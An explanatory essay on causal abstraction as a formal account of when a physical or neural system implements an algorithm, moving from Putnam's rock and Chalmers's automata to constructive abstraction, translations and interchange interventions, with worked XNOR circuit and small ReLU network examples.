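# Causal abstraction as a formal theory of when a neural system implements an algorithm

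## What it means for a physical system to run an algorithm

Causal abstraction is a formal theory of how a detailed causal description of a system relates to a simpler one. Philosophers and machine learning researchers use it to say when a physical system, such as a brain or an artificial neural network, runs a particular algorithm. They hold, roughly, that the system runs the algorithm when interventions on the system's parts have the effects that the algorithm predicts, under a suitable mapping between the two. Philosophers call this relation *implementation*, and they were debating it long before there were trained networks to test their theories on.

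Two systems can give the same answers and still work differently. One laptop may sort lists by selection sort (find the smallest item, move it to the front, repeat with the rest) and another by mergesort (sort each half, then merge the halves). Both return the same sorted lists, but their running times offer a clue to the difference. Curtis-Trudel points out in *Computation in Context* that selection sort's running time grows with the square of the list's length *n*, while mergesort's grows only as *n* log *n*. Chalmers (1996), in *Does a Rock Implement Every Finite-State Automaton?*, describes two machines that lack even this clue. One outputs zero whatever number it receives. The other works through an exhaustive calculation to find out whether the number is prime, outputting zero at every step, and then outputs zero whether or not the number is prime. Nobody who watched only the outputs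 could tell the two apart, yet only the second tests for primes. The problem is to identify what fact about the machines makes this true.

More data alone would not settle which algorithm a system runs. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) imagine a neuroscientist who can record and alter any activity in a brain, and they recall a long line of authors who argued that even this scientist would be far from understanding thought. Researchers already have nearly that much access to artificial networks, limited mainly by available computing power. They can read every number in a network and still not know which algorithm it runs, or what would make a claim about its algorithm correct.

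### The simple mapping account

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computation in Physical Systems* traces one of the earliest answers to papers that Hilary Putnam wrote in the 1960s. Philosophers now call it the simple mapping account. Think of a computation as a set of formal states together with a rule for which state follows which. A physical system *P* implements a computation *M* on two conditions:

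1. One can group the microphysical states of *P* into types, and there is a function *f* that takes each type to a state of *M*.
2. Whenever *P* is in a state of type p1, where f(p1) = m1, and the rule of *M* takes m1 to m2, *P* goes into a state of some type p2 where f(p2) = m2.

On one account, a physical system runs an algorithm when its physical states map to computational states and the transitions between them match. This fits ordinary computers well. Engineers treat one range of voltages as "0" and another as "1", and the chip's voltages change in step with the program's states. The account also doesn't specify what the machine is made of, which seems right, since people have built calculators out of cogs as well as transistors.

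The first condition is the problem because it doesn't limit how one may group the states. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a rock that warms in the morning sun from temperature T to T+1, T+2 and T+3. If T and T+2 count as 0, and T+1 and T+3 count as 1, the rock goes through 0, 1, 0, 1. A two-state device that flips between 0 and 1 at each step goes through the same sequence, so on the simple mapping account the rock implements the device.

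### The rock and the wall

Putnam later turned this kind of trick into a proof, in an appendix to his 1988 book *Representation and Reality*. He worked with finite-state automata, machines with a finite list of states and a table that gives the next state. He began with automata that take no input.

Putnam assumes that an ordinary open system never returns to exactly the same total state, because light and gravity from some natural clock outside it keep altering its state. The total states that a rock passes through between 12:00 and 12:07 can be grouped by minute into seven collections, s1 to s7. Since no total state recurs, the collections do not overlap. Putnam's example automaton alternates between states A and B, so over seven steps it should go through ABABABA. He defines a physical state *a* as "being in s1 or s3 or s5 or s7" and a physical state *b* as "being in s2 or s4 or s6", then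 maps *a* to A and *b* to B. The rock goes through *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, *b*, *a*, which is what the automaton's table requires. The construction does not depend on the rock or on the choice of A and B. For a more intricate automaton, one writes out the sequence of states it would go through and groups the minutes to match.

Curtis-Trudel reaches the same conclusion more abstractly, with an argument from model theory. If a system has as many state types as the computation has states, we can pair them one to one and stipulate that one physical type leads to another exactly when the first type's paired state leads to the second's. The two structures are then isomorphic by construction, and the only physical fact the argument uses is the number of state types. A fair objection is that the rock need not ever undergo the transitions stipulated this way. Putnam's version avoids this objection,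 at least for a single run, because he groups the physical states that the rock passes through during that run.

Putnam granted that a rock cannot implement an automaton with inputs and outputs that the rock lacks. For such automata he made a more modest claim, that any system with the right dependence of outputs on inputs implements *every* automaton with that dependence. If this holds, then of the two machines that give the same answers, the one that always outputs zero is also testing for primes. Putnam applied the result to functionalism, the view that having a mind is a matter of having the right functional organisation. If any system with the right behaviour also has that organisation, functionalism reduces to behaviourism.

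Searle (1990), in *Is the Brain a Digital Computer?*, reached a similar conclusion with a much simpler argument. He told the American Philosophical Association that the wall behind him was implementing Wordstar, a word processor, because some pattern of molecule movements in the wall had the same formal structure as the program. He argued that a big enough wall implements any program, including whatever program the brain is supposed to run. He did not construct a mapping from the wall to any program, and his argument relied on the wall's size and the lack of any rule against strange groupings of molecule movements.

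Searle's deeper objection is that a physical system computes only relative to an observer. Engineers define a carburettor by its physical effects, so not every material will do. Computer scientists define a computer by an assignment of 0s and 1s, and Searle thinks someone always has to make that assignment. In his words, "syntax is not intrinsic to physics". He concedes that a tighter definition, which required causal relations among program states, could probably avoid the result that walls compute everything. But he thinks this would not answer his objection, because the 0s and 1s would still depend on an observer.

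If either argument is sound, we can't explain a system's behavior by saying which algorithm it implements. Curtis-Trudel's reason is that such explanations depend on a contrast between algorithms. Saying that a laptop is slow because it uses selection sort implies that it would have been faster with mergesort, which makes no sense if the laptop already implements mergesort and every other sorting algorithm. Similarly, if a robot implements every path-finding algorithm at once, we have no grounds for predicting that it will take one path rather than another.

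### Counterfactuals and components

Chalmers accepts Putnam's premise about the rock but objects to his reading of "whenever" in the second condition of the mapping account. Putnam takes it to cover only what happens between 12:00 and 12:07. But a machine runs an algorithm only if it *would* go into a state of type p2 if it *were* in one of type p1, however it got there. A cloud at 12:03 might have put the rock into states outside all seven collections, so the step from *a* to *b* was never reliable. Putnam did argue that *a* determines *b*, but he relied on the conditions at the rock's boundary during the following minute, which comes close to assuming what he had to show. Most automata also have transitions that a given run never uses. If the table has such a transition from C to D, the rock needs some state that would lead to a counterpart of D, but Putnam's grouping of the seven minutes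 contains no counterpart of C. His mapping matches a *trace*, the record of one run, and leaves out the rest of the table that defines the automaton.

Putnam had anticipated an appeal to counterfactuals and objected that counterfactuals rest on vague judgements about which possible worlds resemble ours. Chalmers replies that his conditionals need no such judgements because, like laws of nature, they cover every case in which the condition holds, however much it differs from what actually happens.

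Part of Putnam's result survives this. In *Counterfactuals cannot count*, Bishop (2002) argues only for the weaker claim that, over a finite period, every open system implements the trace of an automaton's run. That should worry anyone who thinks a mind depends only on what a brain actually does during some period. It is less of a worry for algorithms, because a sorting algorithm is a procedure for any list it could be given, including lists nobody has supplied yet.

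But Chalmers showed, by repairing Putnam's proof, that counterfactuals alone are not enough. Suppose the rock contains a *clock*, a part that reliably steps through a sequence of states, and a *dial*, a part that stays at whatever position it is set to. Let [i, j] denote clock state i with the dial at position j. With the dial at 1, let [1, 1], [2, 1], [3, 1] and so on stand for the automaton's states in the order it visits them. If this run misses a state, let [1, 2] stand for that state, and [2, 2], [3, 2] and so on for the states that follow it. Further dial positions cover any states that remain. Every conditional of the form "if it were in this state, it would go into that one" is then true of the rock. Clocks and dials are also easy to find, since marks on a rock can serve as a dial. Chalmers responds that automata without input were never a serious model of anything, because they can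 only follow a single sequence of states until they loop.

When an automaton takes inputs, its sequence of states depends on them. A clock ignores inputs, so the trick fails. The trick works again if the system also has an *input memory*, a part that enters a different state for every possible history of inputs. We can then map each history to the state the automaton would have reached after it. All the conditionals hold, so the machine that always outputs zero implements the prime tester if it has a dial and an input memory. Chalmers finds this "quite counterintuitive" and concludes that the mistake is to treat a machine's state as a single unit without parts.

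His remedy is the *combinatorial state automaton*, or CSA. Its state is a list of components, [S1, S2, ..., Sn], like the squares of a Turing machine's tape. Its table gives the next value of each component as a function of the current components and the input. To implement a CSA, a physical system must have a separate region for each component, and the conditionals must hold for every combination of values, including those the system would never reach on its own.

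The recorder now fails because a component's next value can depend on the other components. Suppose each component of a three-component system has its own recorder, so that on input I the state [a, b, c] becomes [aI, bI, cI]. If the second component had some other value b', the first would still become aI. But the table may well make the first component's next value depend on the second, in which case aI would have to stand for two different values at once. To avoid this, every component must record everything, so that [a, b, c] becomes [abcI, abcI, abcI]. Each record then triples in length at every step, and after 100 steps it is about 5 × 10^47 times as long as it was. No physical system can do that, so rocks, walls and recorders do not implement a CSA of any complexity.

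Chalmers leaves two problems unsolved. First, the ever-tripling system is impossible in practice but not in logic, and he thinks it still should not count as an implementation. Perhaps each transition should rest on one uniform mechanism, or each state should be causally relevant to what follows, but he does not see how to spell out either idea. Second, the requirement that components occupy separate regions looks too strict. A computer with virtual memory moves a value from place to place, yet the value is still a component of the computation. But dropping the requirement would let "the second component has value 1" stand for any disjunction of states of the whole system, making a CSA no harder to implement than the automaton with unstructured states that it replaced. Some weaker sort of independence may suffice, but he does not say which. The question is pressing for neural networks because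 a single quantity may be spread across many units that also carry other quantities, and because a recent theorem has revived Putnam's worry by showing that any network fits any algorithm, given enough freedom in the mapping.

In reply to Searle's deeper point, Chalmers grants that nearly every system implements several automata and that an observer chooses which of them to discuss. Whether the system implements a given automaton is still an objective question. Curtis-Trudel illustrates this with Frege's example of a pile of playing cards, which is fifty-two if one counts cards and one if one counts packs, though nobody infers from this that counting is trivial. This seems a good answer to the charge that an observer has to choose, but a weaker one to the charge that the observer may choose *anything*, because it works only once something has settled which ways of dividing up the system are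 legitimate.

### Two rival answers

Gualtiero Piccinini's mechanistic account explains computation through mechanisms rather than mappings. As Kersten (2026) summarises it in *Neal Anderson & Gualtiero Piccinini, The Physical Signature of Computation*, computational explanation is a kind of mechanistic explanation, and a computing system is a special kind of functional mechanism, meaning an organised set of parts with a function. Its function is to manipulate "vehicles" (such as strings of digits) by a rule that responds to differences between their portions. Piccinini stresses in *Does Every Physical System Compute?* that only special systems have parts with this function, which excludes the rock. How special they are is open to dispute. When Piccinini set out the view in *Does Computation Require Representation?*, the commenter Eric Thomson asked whether simple enzymes might qualify. Piccinini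 has since developed, with Neal Anderson, a "robust mapping account", which requires a physical state to carry exactly as much information about the rest of the computation as the formal state it stands for. The warming rock fails this test because its temperature indicates which 0 in the sequence it has reached, while the formal state 0 is the same at every step. Kersten wonders whether the new account makes the older one obsolete.

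Other philosophers hold that computing is the processing of representations, or in Jerry Fodor's slogan, "no computation without representation". On this view, the rock computes nothing because its temperatures do not stand for anything. Piccinini denies that computation needs representation. The view may also get the order of explanation wrong. Many philosophers think that an internal state represents what it does partly because of its causal role, meaning what causes it and what it causes. But identifying that role requires first dividing the system into the right parts, and Geiger and colleagues argue that the algorithm helps to supply that division. If so, loose standards for implementation will produce spurious representations too, and requiring representation is not enough to tighten them.

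### Causal models and hard interventions

Like Chalmers, Geiger and colleagues hold that the causal relations among a system's parts determine what it computes, but they replace his conditionals with the standard tools that statisticians and computer scientists use to reason about causes.

A **causal model** consists of a set of **variables**, each with a range of possible values, and a **mechanism** for each variable. The mechanism is a function that computes the variable's value from the values of certain other variables, called its parents. A variable without parents has a constant for its mechanism. If no variable depends on itself through a loop, one can run the model by starting with the variables that have no parents, then computing those that depend on them, until every variable has a unique value. Familiar models of computation fit this format easily. The variables of a Turing machine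 are the cells of its tape, and the variables of a CSA are its components.

In the *hierarchical equality* task, you see two pairs of objects and decide whether the pairs are alike in being "same" or "different". The answer is yes for two circles and two squares, since both pairs are "same". It is also yes for a circle with a square and a triangle with a star, since both pairs are "different". The answer is no for two circles and a square with a star, since only the first pair is "same". The task is called hierarchical because the answer is a judgement of equality about two judgements of equality.

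When the objects are 0s and 1s, a circuit of three XNOR gates solves the task. An XNOR gate outputs 1 if its two inputs are equal and 0 if they differ. As a causal model, the circuit has four input variables, A1 to A4, and three others. B1 compares the first pair (A1 and A2), B2 compares the second pair (A3 and A4), and C compares B1 with B2 and gives the answer.

A **hard intervention** replaces the mechanism of one or more variables with a constant. If the inputs are 1, 1, 0, 1, the first pair matches and the second does not, so B1 is 1, B2 is 0, and C is 0. We can then fix B2 at 1 and run the model again.

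| | A1 | A2 | A3 | A4 | B1 | B2 | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| B2 fixed at 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

The inputs don't change, and A3 and A4 still differ. But B2 no longer depends on them, and C, which depends on A3 and A4 only through B2, changes from 0 to 1. During the intervention, C equals B1 whatever the values of A3 and A4, so the circuit now computes only whether A1 and A2 match.

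A second circuit, also made of three XNOR gates, pairs the inputs differently: its first gate compares A1 with A3, its second compares A2 with A4, and its third compares the results. When the inputs are 0s and 1s, the two circuits agree on all sixteen cases, because each outputs 1 exactly when the number of 1s among the inputs is even. They don't always agree when there are more than two kinds of object. On the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, both output 0. If the second gate is then fixed at 1, the original circuit's output changes to 1, while the other's stays at 0 because its second gate was already at 1. The circuits therefore give the same answers but run different algorithms, and a single internal intervention is enough to tell them apart. This intervention is easy to specify because both circuits are drawn with labelled gates. A brain or a trained network has no such labels, so before fixing B2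 at 1, one has to say which physical states count as B2 being 1.

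## The formal condition for implementation

A mapping from the system's states to the algorithm's states is needed to specify which physical states count as B2 being 1. This mapping alone is not enough to show implementation, since, as Putnam argued, one can be constructed even for a rock. Theorists of causal abstraction therefore add a second mapping, from interventions on the system to interventions on the algorithm. They require that the state the system reaches after an intervention map to the state the algorithm reaches after the corresponding intervention.

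### Two routes to one result

Let L be the *low-level model*, a detailed causal model of the system, and let H be the *high-level model*, a causal model that expresses the candidate algorithm. Geiger, Harding and Icard write the requirement as one equation:

τ(Run(L_i)) = Run(H_ω(i))

The symbols have these meanings:

- *i* is an intervention on the low-level model, such as holding two neurons at zero, and L_i is the model with that intervention in force.
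- Run(L_i) is the complete list of values that the variables take when we run L_i.
- τ (tau) is a function that turns a complete list of low-level values into a complete list of high-level values.
- ω (omega) is a function that turns a low-level intervention into a high-level one, so ω(i) is the algorithm's counterpart of *i*.
- Run(H_ω(i)) is the complete list of values in the algorithm once ω(i) is in force.

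In *Abstracting Causal Models*, Beckers and Halpern (2018) describe the two sides of such an equation as two routes from the same starting point. On one route, we intervene on the detailed model L, let it run, and translate the result. On the other, we translate the intervention, apply it to the algorithm H, and let H run. If both routes give the same result for every intervention *i* that ω covers, H is an **exact transformation** of L.

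These interventions usually include the empty one, which changes nothing. For the empty intervention, the equation requires only that an ordinary run of the system translates into an ordinary run of the algorithm. Putnam's mapping for the rock satisfied the equation only in this case.

Both functions can be partial, so some low-level states and interventions may have no counterpart in H. But every state and intervention in the algorithm H must have a counterpart in the system L. The function ω must also preserve order. For example, removing both bulbs from a lamp includes removing the first, so the counterpart of removing both must include the counterpart of removing the first.

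The idea comes from Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*. Their models involve chance, so an intervention yields a probability distribution over outcomes, and the two routes must lead to the same distribution. They illustrate a failure of this condition with research on cholesterol. Researchers once treated total blood cholesterol as a cause of heart disease and used diets to change it. Some studies found that a higher total made heart disease more likely, while others found the opposite. The total is the sum of LDL, which raises the risk, and HDL, which lowers it. One diet can raise the total through LDL and another can raise it equally through HDL, with opposite effects on the heart. In the simpler model, both diets become the same intervention, "set total cholesterol to this level", which has only one effect. The equation must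 therefore fail for at least one of the diets.

### Why the equation is too lenient

Beckers and Halpern agreed that intervening on the low-level model and then applying τ must give the same result as applying τ and then making the corresponding high-level intervention, but they thought exact transformation was far too permissive. In one of their examples, two unrelated models each have only one possible outcome, and only the empty intervention is allowed. Each model is then an exact transformation of the other, using a τ that sends every state of one model to the other's single outcome.

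Another example includes some real interventions. It uses two models, each with variables X1 and X2 that can be 0 or 1. In the "copying" model, X2 copies X1, while in the "separate" model, each variable gets its value from its own outside source. The only interventions allowed are fixing X1 alone in the copying model and fixing both variables at the same value in the separate model. If ω pairs "fix X1 at 1" with "fix both at 1", and does the same for 0, the outcomes agree. Each model is then again an exact transformation of the other, even though X1 causes X2 only in the copying model.

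An unrestricted ω can hide the difference. Here τ maps every state to itself, but ω maps an intervention on one variable to an intervention on two. Beckers and Halpern fix this by letting τ determine ω. An intervention on L allows all the low-level states that contain the values it fixes, and τ maps these to a set of high-level states. If some high-level intervention allows exactly that set, it is the counterpart of the low-level intervention. Otherwise, the low-level intervention has no counterpart.

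### Grouping variables

The strictest of Beckers and Halpern's definitions builds τ from a grouping of variables. For each variable of the algorithm, we choose a set of low-level variables to stand for it. The sets must not overlap, and we ignore any low-level variables left over. For each set, we choose a function from the joint values of its members to the values of the algorithm variable it stands for. Together these functions determine τ and also ω, which covers the interventions that fix every member of one or more sets, and translates them set by set. If τ and ω satisfy the equation, H is a **constructive abstraction** of L.

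An election example in Beckers and Halpern's paper shows why ω covers only whole sets. There are 99 voters in three groups of 33, and the members of a group all respond to campaign advertisements in the same way. The high-level model records how many votes each group casts for the proposition and which side wins. Fixing all 33 votes in a group corresponds to fixing that group's total in the high-level model. Forcing only one person to vote yes has no high-level counterpart, because the group's total still depends on the other 32 votes.

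This is close to Chalmers's requirement that each component of a computation occupy its own region of the physical system. It also has the same difficulty, since some sensible summaries of a system don't divide its variables into separate sets. The kinetic energy of a falling object depends on its mass and velocity, and its potential energy depends on its mass and height. To get both energies by grouping these variables, we would have to put mass in two groups.

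Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2025), in *Causal Abstraction*, adapted these definitions to artificial neural networks. They left out probability because the networks they considered always compute the same output from the same input. They also allowed a wider range of interventions, so that the definitions can handle quantities that share neurons.

### A network to check by hand

Geiger, Harding and Icard illustrate constructive abstraction with a small network that solves the hierarchical equality task for 0s and 1s. Its thirteen variables are four inputs (X1 to X4), a first hidden layer (H1 to H4), a second hidden layer (labeled G1 to G4 here) and an output Y. Each hidden and output unit adds up its weighted inputs and applies ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves other numbers unchanged.

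The first hidden layer computes the differences within each pair:

- H1 = ReLU(X1 − X2) and H2 = ReLU(X2 − X1)
- H3 = ReLU(X3 − X4) and H4 = ReLU(X4 − X3)

If X1 and X2 match, H1 and H2 are both 0. If they differ, one of the two units is 1 and the other is 0. The sum H1 + H2, which we can call *p*, is therefore 0 for a matching first pair and 1 for a differing one. Let *q* be the corresponding sum H3 + H4 for the second pair. The rest of the network then computes:

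- G1 = ReLU(p − q) and G2 = ReLU(q − p)
- G3 = ReLU(p) and G4 = ReLU(q)
- Y = ReLU(G1 + G2 − 0.99·G3 − 0.99·G4)

G1 and G2 sum to |p − q|, so Y = ReLU(|p − q| − 0.99(p + q)).

To compare the network with the circuit of three XNOR gates, let each input Xi stand for Ai, H1 and H2 together for B1, H3 and H4 together for B2, and Y for C. The second hidden layer has no counterpart in the circuit. B1 is 1 if H1 and H2 are equal, and 0 otherwise. The same test on H3 and H4 gives B2. C is 1 if Y is 0 or less, and 0 if Y is positive.

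| First pair | Second pair | p | q | Y | C in the circuit | Y with +0.99 instead |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| same | same | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| different | same | 1 | 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.99 |
| same | different | 0 | 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1.99 |
| different | different | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.98 |

With the weights at −0.99, Y is 0 exactly when the circuit outputs 1. The last column shows why the example needs the minus signs. With +0.99, two differing pairs would give 1.98, which translates to 0, while the circuit outputs 1.

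For inputs of 0 and 1, the network doesn't need G3 and G4, because |p − q| is already 0 in the right cases. They matter in a larger version that Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues describe, which has minus signs in the same places in its output formula. In that version, each object is a pair of real numbers, so two pairs of objects can both differ, but by unequal amounts. The subtraction stops those unequal amounts from counting as a mismatch.

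So far we have compared only ordinary runs, so we now test an intervention. With the inputs 1, 1, 0, 1, fixing B2 at 1 changed the circuit's output from 0 to 1. The corresponding intervention in the network fixes H3 and H4 at 0.

| | H1, H2 | H3, H4 | Y | B1, B2, C after translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary run | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 1, 0, 0 |
| H3 and H4 fixed at 0 | 0, 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 1, 1, 1 |

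The translated values agree with the circuit's in both rows. We don't need to work through the other interventions on B1 and B2 one at a time, because Y depends on the first hidden layer only through *p* and *q*, and their four combinations are already in the larger table.

This argument depends on *p* and *q* always being 0 or 1, so the mapping must cover only the values that H1 and H2 take on some input: (0, 0), (1, 0) and (0, 1). Suppose we fix H1 and H2 both at 1, which no input does. They are equal, so the test as stated makes B1 equal to 1, but *p* is now 2. If the second pair matches, Y is 2 − 1.98 = 0.02, which translates to C = 0, while the circuit gives C = 1. Geiger, Harding and Icard build this limit on the mapping into constructive abstraction in general. Experimenters can stay within it by copying values from a run on a different input, which is called an interchange intervention.

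We can also get from the network to the circuit in steps. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that any grouping of this kind breaks down into three operations. *Marginalisation* removes variables, here the second hidden layer, and connects Y directly to H1 to H4. *Variable merge* combines H1 and H2 into a single variable whose values are pairs of numbers, and does the same for H3 and H4. *Value merge* then treats (1, 0) and (0, 1) as one value, which we call 0, and renames (0, 0) as 1. It also renames the two possible values of Y, 0 and 0.01, as 1 and 0. The value merge discards the network's information about which of the two objects was larger, which the algorithm doesn't use.

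The example also illustrates a distinction from *Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026). The paper restates the theory in category theory, a branch of mathematics about how processes compose, and distinguishes two kinds of abstraction. An *upward* abstraction maps each specific low-level intervention to its high-level counterpart. Here, fixing H3 at 1 and H4 at 0 maps to fixing B2 at 0, and so does fixing H3 at 0 and H4 at 1. Exact transformations are upward abstractions. A *downward* abstraction maps a high-level question that leaves the value open, such as "what happens if we override B2?", to its low-level version, "what happens if we override H3 and H4?". Most papers present constructive abstraction as upward, but Lorenz and Tull argue that it is more fundamentally downward. In their view, its core is the claim about which parts of the system play which role, and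 the matching of particular values follows from that.

### Translating before grouping

Trained networks are rarely this tidy. Geiger, Harding and Icard report that researchers found no groups of neurons that could stand for B1 and B2 in a network trained on the hierarchical equality task. The researchers did find suitable variables when they described a hidden layer's activations along rotated axes.

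Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues show what a rotation does with a model that outputs 1 only when both of its inputs are 1. Between the inputs X1 and X2 and the output Z, it has two variables (call them R1 and R2) that hold the inputs rotated by 20 degrees:

- R1 = 0.94·X1 + 0.34·X2
- R2 = −0.34·X1 + 0.94·X2

The mechanism for Z undoes the rotation, adds the two recovered numbers, and checks whether the sum is 2. R1 and R2 together therefore preserve both inputs exactly, but each variable is a mixture of the two inputs.

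Suppose the inputs are 0 and 1, so that R1 is 0.34 and R2 is 0.94. To change the stored record of X1 from 0 to 1 without changing the record of X2, we have to raise R1 to 1.28 and lower R2 to 0.60. If both inputs were 0, the same change would require setting R1 to 0.94 and R2 to −0.34. The right values depend on X2, so no hard intervention on R1 and R2 works for every input.

Changing the record of X1 becomes simple once we describe the model in other variables. A **translation** is an invertible function from the states of a model to states over a new set of variables, so it loses no information. To find the mechanisms for the new variables, we translate a state back into the old variables, apply the old mechanisms, and translate the result forward again. In the example, rotating R1 and R2 back by 20 degrees gives new variables S1, which copies X1, and S2, which copies X2. Z then indicates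 whether S1 + S2 = 2. We can now change the record of X1 by fixing S1 at 1.

A translation also handles the falling object by describing it with kinetic energy, potential energy and mass instead of velocity, height and mass. This loses no information if mass is positive and we treat velocity as speed only. We can then ignore mass and keep the two energies as separate variables.

Fixing S1 at 1 must still correspond to some operation on R1 and R2. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues call this operation an *interventional*. An interventional takes a model's old mechanisms and returns new ones, and hard interventions are a special case. Here, the new mechanisms compute R1 and R2 as before, rotate the result back, overwrite S1 with 1, and rotate forward again.

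Interventionals in general are far too permissive, because any operation that turns one model into another over the same variables is an interventional. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues single out the sets of interventionals that behave like hard interventions in two respects:

1. Operations on different variables give the same result in either order.
2. If two operations target the same variable, the later one cancels the earlier.

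An **intervention algebra** is a set of operations that combine in the same way as hard interventions. The operations that fix one digit of a whole number are an example. Starting from 347, we can set the tens digit to 9 and the units digit to 0 in either order and get 390. If we then set the tens digit to 2, the 2 replaces the 9 and we get 320. These operations behave as if each digit were a separate variable. An operation that flips whatever value a binary variable was about to take cannot belong to an intervention algebra, because using it twice restores the original value, so the second use does not replace the first.

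Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues prove that the interventionals from a translation always form an intervention algebra. Every translation is also an exact transformation. Even if the new variables look strange, one can intervene on each separately, without side effects on the others.

### The definition of implementation

Geiger, Harding and Icard combine the two steps, first re-describing the low-level state and then grouping the new variables. H is an **abstraction-under-translation** of L if some translation of L has H as a constructive abstraction. They define implementation in these terms. A system L implements a computational model H if and only if H is an abstraction-under-translation of L, relative to a suitable class C of translations.

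The class C contains the translations that we allow. It could contain only rotations, all invertible linear functions, or every invertible function. The definition is incomplete until someone specifies C, because a network may implement an algorithm relative to one class but not relative to a smaller one. This makes precise the problem that Chalmers left open. If C contains only the translation that changes nothing, each component must have its own set of low-level variables, much as he required. As C grows, components may overlap more, and the condition for implementation becomes easier to meet. Philosophers and machine learning researchers disagree about how large C should be.

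The definition also relates two causal models. A physical object such as a rock or a brain is not a causal model, so any precise claim that it implements an algorithm must begin with a causal model of it. The claim is then that this model describes the object correctly and that the algorithm is an abstraction of the model, and either part could be false.

For an artificial network, the first part takes little work, since the program that runs the network already specifies its variables and mechanisms. For a brain, someone has to decide whether the variables are the voltages of single cells, the firing rates of groups of cells, or something else. Searle could object that this makes implementation depend on an observer again. But the causal model the observer chooses predicts what would happen under interventions, and those predictions can be wrong.

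### A circuit that stores the answer

Another of Geiger, Harding and Icard's examples, a circuit they call M*, shows more clearly how much a translation can do. It has the same four inputs and output C as the XNOR circuit, with two variables, D1 and D2, in between. D1 compares A1 with A2, as B1 does. D2 computes the final answer directly from all four inputs instead of comparing A3 with A4, and C copies D2.

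No grouping of M*'s own variables yields the XNOR circuit. D1 would have to stand for B1 or B2, but fixing D1 never changes the answer, because only D2 affects C. In the XNOR circuit, changing either B1 or B2 always changes the answer.

A translation removes the obstacle by setting B1 to D1, and B2 to 1 if D1 and D2 are equal and 0 if they differ. This gives the right value for B2 in an ordinary run because the final answer, D2, is 1 exactly when the two pairs both match or both differ. Comparing it with D1, the judgement on the first pair, therefore recovers the judgement on the second. The translation is invertible because B1 and B2 together determine D1 and D2. The translated model is the XNOR circuit, so M* implements that circuit relative to any C that contains this translation.

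The price is that simple interventions on the XNOR circuit become complicated operations on M*:

| Intervention on the XNOR circuit | Operation on M* |
|---|---|
| Fix B1 at 1 | Fix D1 at 1, and make D2 test whether A3 and A4 match |
| Fix B1 at 0 | Fix D1 at 0, and make D2 test whether A3 and A4 differ |
| Fix B2 at 1 | Leave D1 alone, and make D2 test whether A1 and A2 match |
| Fix B2 at 0 | Leave D1 alone, and make D2 test whether A1 and A2 differ |

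(Geiger, Harding and Icard say the operation in the first row fixes B1 at 0, but it fixes B1 at 1.) Even these descriptions hold only if we have not already overridden B1 or B2. If we have fixed B2 at 1 and then fix B1 at 0, D2 must become the constant 0 rather than a test of A3 and A4. The operations form an intervention algebra only if they take account of earlier ones in this way.

Geiger, Harding and Icard are inclined to accept that M* counts as running the algorithm. For every intervention on the XNOR circuit, there is an operation on M* that produces the predicted result. B1 and B2 can also be changed independently. If causal explanation is about knowing what would happen if things were different, it is hard to see what else M* should have to satisfy.

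Geiger, Harding and Icard admit that many people will feel that M* does not really run the algorithm, and they trace this feeling to ideas about what makes a good explanation. Imagine a child who solves the task with a pair of shapes and a pair of faces, and who can also tell an up arrow from a down arrow. If she runs the XNOR algorithm, some part of her judges whether the second pair match. Once that part can take arrows as well as faces, the rest of the algorithm works as before, so we can expect her to solve the task with arrows. If she works like M*, she makes no separate judgement about the second pair, and we have much less reason to expect this. In that case, they think, the XNOR algorithm would be a poor explanation of her success, even though she implements it.

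But the feeling may reflect more than a preference for useful explanations. In the rotated model, the mechanism for Z undoes the rotation, so a later stage of the system recovers and uses the two stored records. Nothing in M* does the same for B2. C copies D2 and ignores D1, and only the translation compares D1 with D2. Geiger, Harding and Icard would reply that B2 makes a difference to the output in the sense that matters, because the operation for changing B2 changes C as the algorithm predicts. That is true, but the operation works by replacing the function that D2 computes, so it seems weaker evidence about how M* works when nobody intervenes.

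A stricter matching condition would not exclude M* either. Lorenz and Tull propose one under which each mechanism of the algorithm, and not only each intervention, must correspond to some arrangement of low-level mechanisms. M* meets this condition if we allow the translation, because the translated model and the XNOR circuit have the same mechanisms. We can exclude M* only by excluding the translation. Restricting the class C to rotations would do so, because every rotation maps (0, 0) to itself, while this translation maps D1 = 0 and D2 = 0 to B1 = 0 and B2 = 1. But M* would then fail because of a restriction on C that the matching condition does not justify.

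## Testing the condition by swapping internal states

An experimenter who wants to fix B1 at 1 in a trained network doesn't know which activations represent "the first pair matches". But she can run the network on an input whose first pair matches, copy the relevant activations, and paste them into a run on another input. This is an **interchange intervention**, which many machine learning researchers call activation patching, and it lets her test the formal condition by experiment.

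### One swap, step by step

The experiment starts from a proposed alignment, a claim about which part of the network's state carries which variable of the algorithm. In the hand-built network for hierarchical equality, H1 and H2 together carry B1. The test then goes as follows:

1. Choose two inputs, a *base* and a *source*.
2. Run the network on the source and record the aligned part of its state.
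3. Run the network on the base, but override the aligned part with the recorded values.
4. Let the remaining layers compute an output from the altered state.
5. Do the same in the algorithm: record the variable's value on the source, then fix the variable at that value in a run on the base.
6. Compare the two outputs.

Take 1, 1, 0, 1 as the base and 0, 1, 1, 1 as the source, and swap B1.

| | H1, H2 | H3, H4 | Y | Y as a value of C | B1, B2 in the circuit | C in the circuit |
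|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 0, 0 | 0, 1 | 0.01 | 0 | 1, 0 | 0 |
| Source | 0, 1 | 0, 0 | 0.01 | 0 | 0, 1 | 0 |
| Base after the swap | 0, 1 | 0, 1 | 0 | 1 | 0, 0 | 1 |

The network and the circuit give the same output after the swap. The base and source runs both give 0 without the swap, so the 1 in the last row can't have been copied from either run's output.

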